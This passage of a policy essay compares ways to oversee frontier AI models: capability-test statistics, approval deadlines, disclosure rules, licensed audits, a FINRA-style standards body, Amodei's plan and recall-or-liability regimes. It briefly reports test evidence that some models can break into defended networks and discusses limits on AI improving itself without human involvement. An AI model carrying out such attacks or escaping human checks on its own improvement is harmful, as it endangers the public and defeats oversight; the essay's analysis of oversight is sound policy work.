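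Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous attack in 5% of attempts. A tester who runs it 12 times has a 54% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who runs it 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one. Those 50 runs would cost about $8,400 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. After 12 failures, the tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 22%.

More runs would help, and 299 of them would cost only about $50,000 at the same price per run. If the model failed every time, the tester could be 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%. But that result would apply only to the same model with the same tools on the same network. An attacker can bring better tools, choose a weaker target or guide the model by hand. Drug trial results apply more broadly because future patients aren't looking for ways to make the drug harmful.

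A single successful attack, by contrast, proves that the attack is possible under the test's conditions, and 12 successes in 12 attempts show that it is reliable. Tests can therefore provide stronger evidence that a danger exists than that it doesn't.

A yes can still be reasonable for a model that is far from dangerous. If experts with good tools and no safeguards to get around can't get a model to complete even simple attacks, the model is unlikely to complete a difficult one. Irregular's odd results for medium and hard challenges suggest leaving a wide margin. Most new models would probably pass such a test easily. A yes is harder to justify for the few models at the frontier, which are the ones an approval step is for.

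Proof that a model is dangerous also does not settle whether an agency should refuse it. Both Astra models can break into a defended network, and OpenAI released them with safeguards it considered strong enough. On the evidence of Zero Energy alone, an agency could reasonably forbid their release without safeguards. To decide whether the safeguards were good enough, it would have to try to break them, and failing would again prove less than succeeding. For a model this strong, testers could honestly report at most that a particular version, with particular safeguards, had withstood everything they tried in the time they had.

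## Which designs reduce which risk?

Every proposal for overseeing frontier models has to specify who checks them, what standard the checkers apply, and what happens after a bad result. Each choice tends to lower one risk and raise another. For example, a short deadline limits delay but makes a careless review more likely.

### An approval step with a deadline

Congress could let an agency refuse to approve a model, but require the agency to publish its criteria, decide by a fixed date, give written reasons and allow appeals. Michelle De Mooy has made similar suggestions for the current framework. Published criteria and reasons would make decisions more consistent and easier to challenge in court.

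The law would have to specify whether a model is released or held if reviewers miss the deadline. Suppose they miss it for 20 models and, as in the earlier invented example, holding a safe model does 5 units of harm and releasing a dangerous one does 50. If one of the 20 is dangerous, releasing them all does 50 units of harm and holding them all does 95. If four are dangerous, releasing them all does 200 and holding them all does 80. Holding by default is the better rule once more than about 9% of the models with unfinished reviews are dangerous. The share may well be that high, because reviewers probably spend longest on the models that worry them.

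The law can either allow or block a model's release when the review deadline passes without a decision, and either default gives someone a reason to stall. If release is allowed, the developer gains by being slow to provide access and answer questions. Congress could prevent that by starting the review period only when the developer has handed over everything on a published list. If release is blocked, an official can keep the model off the market by doing nothing, and a court has no written reason to examine.

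US merger law offers a compromise. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If the antitrust agencies do nothing, the merger can go ahead. The agencies can extend the wait by demanding more documents, as they have for about 2% of mergers in recent years, but they generally have to go to court to stop the deal. Extended investigations often take most of a year, so a version for AI would also need a limit on the extension.

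Reviewers could be required to prove by a deadline that a model is dangerous, or else allow its release. This would suit the available tests, which are much better at proving that a danger exists than that it doesn't. It would also resemble what the Supreme Court required of film censors in *Freedman v. Maryland*. But a model that worried reviewers could be released if they couldn't prove their case in time.

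A right of appeal protects companies from wrongful refusals, but it can make false approvals more likely. Only the developer has an obvious reason to appeal, and it will never appeal an approval, so an agency that wants to avoid losing in court can do so by approving more models. To counter this, Congress could let outsiders challenge approvals, or have a second team re-examine a random sample of them. Outsiders played a similar role in the Plan B case.

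### Testing and disclosure without a veto

The government could instead require every frontier developer to submit its models for testing, then publish the results and let the developer decide whether to release. Officials could not trade approval for favors, and a late report wouldn't delay a launch. They could still do political damage by exaggerating or burying a finding, so the law would need to set a publication date that they could not change.

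Publishing test results works best when the people who read them also bear the risk. A family choosing a car can use crash-test ratings to protect itself. But a company choosing an AI model might care a lot about whether the model leaks its data, and much less about whether the model could help someone attack a hospital. Publishing the results could still help the hospital prepare, and a court could later ask why the developer ignored them.

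California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, already requires large developers to publish safety frameworks describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, points out that how California carries out the law will affect AI policy well beyond the state. If officials there accept vague frameworks and incident reports, a national law copied from California's would probably produce vague ones too.

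In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have the Energy Department test advanced models. A developer could not release a model without taking part and providing the material the department asked for, including the model's weights. But the bill doesn't set a score that a model must reach. The energy secretary would use the results to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight.

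The bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that break its rules. A company earning $5 million a day from a new model could pay that and keep $4 million a day, so officials would need to impose much larger fines or get a court order to stop it.

### Checking the company instead of each model

Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who complained that nobody knew the requirements for a license, wants the government to oversee developers as organizations. Before he joined the administration, he and Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

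Ball gives several reasons in his June 2026 essay, *What Should Be Done*. Companies release many models, and a threshold based on computing power soon becomes outdated because developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. A developer can also cause harm with a model it uses only internally. Future models may keep learning after release and differ from one user to the next, which would leave reviewers without a fixed product to approve.

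Ball proposes that the government license private auditors to check whether each company follows its own safety framework. He thinks private organizations could pay technical experts more than the government can and buy computing power faster. They might also win other countries' trust more easily. A law could make certification compulsory, or the government could reward it by buying only from certified companies or by protecting them from some lawsuits.

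Auditing companies against their own rules would remove most of the delay, because a company would not have to wait for a decision on each model. It would also give officials fewer chances to delay a particular release to extract concessions. But an auditor can then approve a company that wrote weak rules. Ball accepts this criticism. He replies that the leading developers are best placed to write good frameworks now, and that auditors working within those frameworks would learn enough to write common standards later. That is a reasonable way to start, but it gives companies the most influence in the early years, when people are still forming habits and expectations.

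In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht worries that the government's ability to oversee AI could decline. Officials with little expertise would struggle to notice bad auditing, much as the FAA struggled to check Boeing's work on MCAS. He also worries that governments might exempt models they consider important to national security, which could be the most dangerous ones.

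Protection from lawsuits is the riskiest part of Ball's idea. *Liability for Misuse of Models* describes an earlier version that would have protected certified developers when other people misused their models, but not when the developers themselves lost control of a model. If certificates were too easy to get, the protection would remove a reason for developers to be careful, and certification would do little to replace it.

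### What happened when auditors stopped depending on the companies

In most private auditing, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and an auditor who reports bad news may lose the next contract. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to reduce this conflict of interest. State law required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes the two-year experiment, in which the researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system.

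Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting the plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust, when 59% did. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones improved.

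Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the system mattered more than their character. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each change contributed, and random assignment without the rechecks might have had a much smaller effect.

The lesson is harder to apply to AI. An engineer can check a pollution audit by measuring the chimney's smoke again, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether an AI company's safeguards are good enough. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants. With only five or six AI developers, an auditor would soon audit the same company again and might hope to work there.

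The cost of repeating some audits would not be a serious obstacle. If five developers each needed a $10 million audit every year, having a second team repeat one audit chosen at random would raise the annual total from $50 million to $60 million.

### The audit bills in the House

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included a version of Ball's idea in the Great American AI Act, a broad bill they released as a discussion draft in June 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), frontier developers would have to publish reports on their models and report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department's testing center. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor licensed by the center.

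A large developer that broke the draft's rules could face fines and court orders, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also limit state laws on the subject for three years.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The developer would also have to follow the framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether it had done so.

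The bill partly addresses the complaint that companies would write their own rules, because a new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. For the very largest developers, licensed auditors would also judge whether the company reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk, given the likelihood and size of each.

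This principle is sensible but would be very hard to apply. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $1 trillion disaster. It passes if the chance of disaster is 1%, for an expected loss of $10 billion, and fails if the chance is 3%, for an expected loss of $30 billion. No current test can distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, so two auditors could reach opposite answers and both defend them.

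The bill does give auditors a strong reason to be strict. An auditor would lose its license if the models it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. But the developer would choose the auditor for the yearly check. The bill bars developers and auditors from having a financial stake in each other, which is weaker protection than the random assignment and common pool in Gujarat. Congress could fix this by having developers pay into a fund and assigning auditors by lot. This would also stop officials from steering a disliked company toward a hostile auditor.

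The size limits leave a larger gap. A developer counts as large only if, over the previous three years, it spent at least $1 billion developing AI and had more than $50 million in revenue. A company that had spent $5 billion on a powerful model but sold nothing would not have to publish a framework. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. That protects small companies, but officials could not respond if developers learned to build dangerous models with much less money and computing power.

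### A standards body that industry pays for

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposes a new body to test AI models. It would be based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI body's board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money, so that the body could afford good staff and enough computing power.

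At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before anyone could offer them in the United States, including foreign and open-weight models. The body would use scores on a set of tests to decide which models counted as frontier. It would update its evaluations perhaps every three months, and would eventually write some that developers had never seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew.

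This design does more than the others to keep the standard up to date. A single body with one set of tests could treat similar models more consistently than several agencies reviewing them separately. Because the obligation would begin only after the tests had worked in practice, companies would be less likely to be delayed by a test that measures nothing useful. But the proposal doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough, and companies would have an interest in never agreeing that they were.

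Capture is the main worry. Because FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms, few of them could threaten its budget by objecting to a decision. But if five developers funded an AI body equally, each would provide 20% of its budget. A compulsory fee fixed in law would reduce this risk, because companies could not withhold money from a body that angered them.

FINRA's record is also mixed. A review it commissioned in 2009 found that FINRA had received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford's fraud years before the scheme collapsed, but had not investigated them properly.

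A private body might also need government agreement before it could keep a model off the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage until the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, an agency would have to review each refusal before it took effect, which would add time and give politicians another chance to interfere.

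### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants oversight to start before a model is ready for release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies need to slow down enough to do the work safely. He outlines a law with five parts, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes in detail:

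- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine every frontier model. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable, but only through a defined process.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with roughly the same access as an employee.
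- A "speed limit" would keep AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement. It could include a wait before a much more capable model helps build the next one.
- The law would also moderate how quickly AI advances across the whole industry.

Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company's own researchers can use a new model, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Unlike a 90-day wait before release, this would let customers use the model while the researchers were still waiting. If a company finished a much stronger model every 105 days, a 60-day wait would give its researchers 45 days with each model before the next was ready, and a 90-day wait would give them only 15. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version.

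The plan would deal with dangers that a test at launch comes too late to prevent. The embedded evaluators could also notice if a company loosened its safeguards after the official test. But they might come to see things as the company does. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stationed examiners inside large banks, and found that its staff had been too deferential to them. Moving evaluators to a different company every year or two would reduce this risk.

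The power to block training gives officials more political leverage over a company than the power to delay one release, because it can threaten the company's future, while a delay can cost it some revenue. Amodei wants a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls." How much protection that gives would depend on details he has not yet worked out, such as who hears an appeal and how fast.

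David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture." He argued that large companies can absorb its fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot. Some on the left also worry about capture. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026), published in the left-leaning *New Republic*, calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

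The strength of Sacks's objection depends on which companies the law covers. In October he criticized a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him saying that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies."

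He has a point about that threshold. If a company rents chips for $2 an hour each, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. His objection is much weaker against a law with the FRONTIER Act's limits. For a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years, a $10 million audit in each of those years would cost 3% of that sum.

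VandeHei and Allen report the other side's reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download and modify them. This is true, but the complaint about cost remains. A short, free test to identify the few dangerous small models would be better than applying the whole plan to everyone.

The proposal to control the industry's pace is more open to the charge that it favors the leading companies. If every company had to slow down by the same amount, the companies now in front, including Anthropic, would stay there. Congress could avoid this by limiting only how far any company may go beyond the best existing model, so that companies further behind could keep catching up.

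Sacks's own position also leaves companies with much power. In September he said it was up to developers to make sure their technology is safe, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). A law written with Anthropic's help might favor Anthropic, but having no binding law lets the company make its own decisions.

On the day Amodei published his plan, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that developers should have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new capability threshold. Reviewing models only at these thresholds would exempt minor updates, so the agency would have fewer models to examine and more time for each. But a company would have an incentive to argue that its new model fell just short of the next threshold.

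### Release first, then recall or sue

Lyons, of the American Enterprise Institute, would rely on developers' caution and on lawsuits. He expects that as courts decide who is responsible for particular harms, their rulings will show which abilities and design choices cause real injuries. Companies could then base standards on experience instead of guesses. He acknowledges that this would be slower and messier than a licensing system, but thinks it would adapt better.

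His approach avoids delay before release and gives officials no approval power to misuse, but it has weaknesses familiar from other dangerous industries. The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits encourage too little care when a company can't pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims may never sue. Both could happen with AI. A company worth $2 billion that enabled $20 billion in damage could pay for only a tenth of it, and a hacked business may never learn which model the attacker used. Shavell also thought lawsuits have an advantage over regulation when companies know more about the risks than officials do, which supports Lyons.

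Compulsory incident reports would make lawsuits more effective, because victims would have a better chance of finding out what happened. The reports would also warn other developers. A power to recall models, sometimes called a kill switch, would let the government act before a court case ended. A recall can't retrieve downloaded weights, so open models would need some check before release even under a system that relied mainly on recalls.

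A recall power also brings back much of the political risk. The June order against Anthropic was in effect a recall, and officials issued it with little explanation. To prevent abuse, Congress could make each emergency recall expire after a week or two unless a judge extended it. Judges could examine classified evidence in private.

### What could pass in 2027?

None of these bills is law, and neither is the proposed AI Kill Switch Act. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce another safety bill within days. Any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

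Democrats will then control both houses, and their leaders want to regulate AI. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful, because she thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of doing nothing.

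A law on audits and disclosure has a better chance of passing than one that requires permission to release a model. It already has sponsors from both parties, and the accord that Trump signed in September leaves open the possibility that its outside audits could become law. The harder fight may be over whether a national standard should replace state rules. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act's single national standard as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A single standard would make the rules more consistent for developers, but a weak one could also stop states such as California from trying something stronger.

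The table gives a rough judgment of each design, assuming that the agency or auditors have enough money to do the work.

| Design | Delay | Rubber-stamping | Capture | Inconsistency | Political use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, with release when time runs out | Limited | Likely if reviewers are rushed | Possible | Lower with published reasons | Lower if officials must go to court |
| Approval, with refusal when time runs out | Could be long | Less likely | Possible | Lower with published reasons | High, because officials can block a model by stalling |
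| Compulsory tests and disclosure, no veto | Little | No approval to give, but weak tests may reassure | Possible in choosing the tests | Easy to see if results are public | Low if officials can't hide results |
| Company audits, with auditors the company chooses | Little | Likely | High | Depends on the auditor | Low |
| Company audits, with auditors drawn by lot and rechecked | Little | Less likely | Lower | Some, but rechecks reveal it | Low |
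| Industry-funded standards body | Up to 30 days, plus any appeal | Possible | High unless the law fixes the fees | Low, with one set of tests | Lower than with an agency |
| Amodei's plan | Time for testing; 60–90 days before use in research | Less likely with evaluators inside | Possible, especially through limits on pace | Depends on the process | High, because officials could also stop training |
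| Release first, with recalls and lawsuits | None before release | No approval to give | Companies make the first decision | Courts and officials may disagree | Low for lawsuits, high for recalls |
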